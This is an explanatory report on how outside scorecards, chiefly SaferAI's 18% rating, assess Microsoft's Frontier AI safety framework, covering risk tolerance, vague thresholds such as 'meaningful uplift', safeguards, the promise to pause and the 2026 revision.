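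METR doesn't assign grades, and its nine elements leave out most of what Microsoft neglected, including reasons for the thresholds and examples of intolerable situations. Having all nine elements therefore doesn't prove that a company kept the pledge. Meta has all nine in METR's table, but the Midas Project listed it among the companies that fell short (though METR reviewed policies from ten months later).

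AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, was much harsher. In a copy from July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Microsoft 0% for sharing information about risks and 1% for planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities. The best scores in those categories were 35% for Anthropic and 26% for Google DeepMind. Microsoft also got 0% both for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse and for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state attackers, where no company scored above 14%.

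Stein-Perlman based the scores on a list of actions that companies could take to improve safety, and on public information about what they were doing. He did not measure them against the Seoul text, so Microsoft could have met all six parts of Commitment II and still scored close to zero. A company that discloses little will also score badly, whatever it does in private. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, before Microsoft revised the Framework.

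The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a more widely reported set of grades. The December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It did not assess Microsoft, so it offers no evidence either way about the company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July 2026 edition, in which Anthropic came first with a C+ and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute concluded that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

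## Why did SaferAI score the framework at 18%?

The Framework lacks several things that regulators expect in older high-risk industries, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk and a way to measure when a company has reached it. Most of Microsoft's competitors leave them out too, and 18% is the median score among the twelve companies SaferAI assessed.

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit based in France, released a review of company frameworks in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Its researchers published the full study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), that December and revised it in March 2026. The study explains every score, with quotations and suggested improvements.

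### How the scoring works

The study has 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate detail and 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

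| Group of criteria | Microsoft | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 24% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 51% |

Microsoft's total is the average of its four group scores: (7 + 13 + 28 + 24) ÷ 4 = 18. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

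An appendix table gives Microsoft 27% for governance and 19% overall, both higher than in the main results table. The difference seems to come from one criterion, internal audit, which is 75% in the appendix table and 50% in the written explanation.

Microsoft did worst on risk identification, where it tied for last place with Cohere and Naver. It scored 0% both for explaining why it left out dangers such as manipulation and for searching for unknown risks. But the group of criteria closest to Commitment II is risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerance, thresholds, the safeguards attached to them and the promise to pause. Microsoft's 13% in that group is more relevant to the Seoul pledge than its 18% overall. The overall score also depends little on what the pledge asked for. Under SaferAI's weights, a perfect statement of risk tolerance would have raised Microsoft's total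 only to about 26%.

### No stated limit on risk

Microsoft scored 7% for setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues say a tolerance should ideally give numbers for both probability and severity. Microsoft scored 25% for expressing a tolerance in words, but 0% for stating probabilities, for consulting the public or regulators, and for justifying any departure from the norms of other industries.

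Even the 25% was for a tolerance that the researchers had to infer. They based it on Microsoft's reference to capabilities that could "threaten national security or pose at-scale public safety risks" and on its descriptions of critical risk. But Microsoft's rule on releasing models sets the limit one level lower, between medium and high. If researchers who studied the document this closely looked for the limit at the wrong level, Microsoft should have stated it more clearly.

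No company scored above 22% here, and none scored above 10% for attaching probabilities to its risk tolerance. But some scored much higher than Microsoft for describing the harms they want to avoid. Meta got 75% for listing catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% for specifying a level of harm from misuse: more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Microsoft could have done either without estimating how likely the harm was.

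### What counts as "meaningful uplift"?

SaferAI uses "key risk indicator" to mean a measurable proxy for risk. It is usually a test of the model's capabilities, with a threshold at which the company must act.

Microsoft scored 22% for its indicators. Stelling and colleagues point out that Microsoft lists six areas of general ability for the first screening but names neither the benchmarks nor the scores that would lead to closer testing. For the deeper assessment, it doesn't define words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". The researchers also wanted each threshold to correspond to a test that Microsoft runs.

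The term "meaningful uplift" leaves a lot open. Suppose Microsoft tests whether a new model helps science graduates plan how to make and deliver a known chemical weapon. Graduates with existing tools get 20% of the steps right, and those who also have the new model get 30%. Microsoft doesn't say whether an improvement of ten percentage points, or by half, is meaningful. It also doesn't say whether testers should count correct steps, complete plans or time saved, or how sure they must be that the difference isn't due to chance.

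The rating depends on those choices, and two competent testers could make them differently. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul footnote on assessing breaches.

OpenAI was more specific than Microsoft about AI that improves AI. One of its thresholds is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Microsoft's closest equivalent is a model "majorly accelerating" AI research and development. But numbers like OpenAI's are rare. Eight of the twelve companies, including Microsoft, scored 10% or less for quantitative indicators.

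The researchers were not entirely consistent about risk modelling. They wrote that Microsoft's thresholds were "grounded in risk modelling", but in another part of the assessment gave the company 0% because they found no evidence that it had a risk model for any of its tracked capabilities.

### Safeguards and the promise to pause

SaferAI also looks for key control indicators, which measure how well safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that succeed. A company should pair the two kinds of indicator, so that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must meet a set standard, such as letting through fewer than 1% of jailbreaks.

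Microsoft scored 11% for its control indicators. Its best score was for security, where it got 50% for describing in words how well it would protect the weights of high-risk and critical models. It got only 10% for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues found "practically no detail" in the requirement for "further review and mitigations", which doesn't specify what the mitigations must achieve. Microsoft got 0% for assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm on its own initiative.

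This is slightly harsh, because Microsoft does require its safeguards to bring the model's rating down to low or medium. But testers measure success on the same verbal scale as before, so they would have to decide whether the model still gave someone meaningful uplift with its safeguards in place.

Microsoft scored 10% on whether it shows that its safeguards would keep risk within its tolerance. It promises to keep risk at "an acceptable level" but doesn't argue that any particular safeguards would do so. The researchers also objected that Microsoft rates a model partly by comparing it with other companies' releases.

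Microsoft scored 25% for promising to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. The researchers called this a clear commitment, but wanted Microsoft to link it to specific thresholds, so that nobody could dispute when a pause was due, and to describe how a pause would work. xAI scored 50% for a much less firm promise, that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The researchers may have given xAI credit for addressing the withdrawal of a model already in use, which the criterion covers and Microsoft doesn't discuss.

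### Where Microsoft did well

Microsoft did better than most of its competitors at saying who makes decisions and how employees can object to them. It had the highest score for internal audit (50%) because the Framework is subject to Microsoft's independent audit procedures. However, Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether auditors would examine the safeguards themselves or only whether staff had followed the rules. Microsoft got 75% for its go/no-go protocol, which sets out who approves a release and on what grounds, and 75% for letting employees report concerns anonymously and protecting them from retaliation.

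The researchers gave Microsoft another 75% for promising to draw out a model's abilities in testing with resources comparable to those of a realistic attacker. A company that tests only how a model responds to simple questions could badly underestimate what a determined criminal would get from it. Microsoft scored 49% on security measures, second only to Amazon's 74%.

These strengths make it more likely that Microsoft would notice a dangerous ability and bring it to the right executives, but they don't give those executives a standard for how much danger is too much.

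### What the 2026 revision changed

The scores apply to the February 2025 Framework. The study quotes the computing-power trigger and the six-monthly deeper assessments, both of which Microsoft dropped a year later.

The new edition answers several of the criticisms. Microsoft now looks for new risks by monitoring incidents and through open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers nobody has listed in advance. It also describes how it models risks but doesn't publish the models, although SaferAI wanted it to. It scored 0% in 2025 for procedures to follow after an incident, and now promises to investigate incidents, report them to regulators where appropriate, and review them afterwards. To protect unreleased weights, it refers to the security levels developed by RAND, a research organisation, but doesn't say which level a high-risk model would need. Google DeepMind had scored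 50% on one criterion for using the same scale.

Microsoft's revised framework would probably lose some of the 75% the company received for frequent testing, because Microsoft no longer repeats the deeper assessment on a fixed schedule. The revision still doesn't define "meaningful uplift" or set an explicit risk tolerance, and its promise to pause is no more specific than before. It would therefore help most with risk identification and governance, and do little to raise the 13% for risk analysis.

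### Should the thresholds be numbers?

In both editions of its framework, Microsoft defends verbal thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to an international reporting scheme run by the OECD, Microsoft wrote that many widely used benchmarks stop being valid as conditions change and translate poorly to real-world settings. A threshold of 60% on a chemistry benchmark, for example, would be precise, but it might be a poor indicator of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

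Part of this defence has independent support. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, and for linking capabilities to it, as a current limitation of such frameworks. SaferAI's own results also support it, since a framework combining every company's best practices would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, but that the methods they need for risk analysis may not exist yet.

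The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that when developers do put numbers on risk, they often rely on experts' estimates rather than historical data.

The forum also describes two kinds of threshold that companies use in sequence. Crossing an enabling capability threshold means that a model may be dangerous and needs more scrutiny or better safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold then determines whether the model is safe enough to release with those safeguards. This is a reasonable answer to some of the criticism, since a threshold that only triggers a closer look can be rough. But Microsoft uses the same four levels for both purposes, so any vagueness in them also affects the decision to release.

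SaferAI replies to Microsoft that numbers need not be inflexible. Microsoft could publish the tests and cut-off scores it uses today, then change them as the science improves. A cautious number might also be less arbitrary than an undefined word. This is a strong reply, because Microsoft's staff have to base their ratings on some kind of test result anyway. Describing unreliable results in words doesn't make them more reliable, and it makes the judgement harder for outsiders to check.

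A numerical definition of meaningful uplift would also need a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes two options, a baseline set at a particular date and one that moves with the tools already available. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft's baseline moves. A fixed baseline is clear, but it may constrain a careful company while its rivals continue. A moving one allows what the forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. This could still happen if Microsoft defined meaningful uplift as ten percentage points but kept its moving baseline.

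How much precision to expect also depends on the document's purpose. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language may suit a company that is still learning how to manage these risks. But it is poorly suited to a document that outsiders use to hold the company to its word, as California's law now allows. Even the forum thinks companies can't decide alone what risk is acceptable, and that the question calls for public discussion and input from many groups. Microsoft's 0% score for consultation is hard to reconcile with that view.

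The state of the science, which Microsoft cites in its defence, is a good reason not to state the probability of a catastrophe. It is a weaker reason for not saying what kind of test result would count as meaningful, or how severe a harm Microsoft is trying to prevent.

### How much weight the score can bear

SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, not what companies did. A company could therefore score well on detailed promises that it broke, and one with careful internal practices would score badly if its document was brief. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results. Similarly, Microsoft got 75% for promising to share information such as test results and risk ratings, but its documents on MAI-Thinking-1 give no risk rating.

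The researchers also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well by defining its thresholds clearly, even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model, so a better score would not have shown that Microsoft's thresholds were safe.

The standard is deliberately aspirational, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Other companies also scored low, so Microsoft's position in the middle of the group is more informative than the 18% itself.

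Some scores depended on judgement, and the researchers made at least one mistake. They gave Microsoft 10% for board oversight, quoting a sentence about its corporate governance procedures only as far as "independent internal audit". In Microsoft's text, the sentence continues with "and board oversight". Even if correcting this raised Microsoft's score on that criterion to 50%, its total would go up by only one percentage point.

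SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. This matters for G42's ranking and for the criteria on which G42 set the best practice. It matters little for Microsoft's position, since the median would still be 18% without G42.
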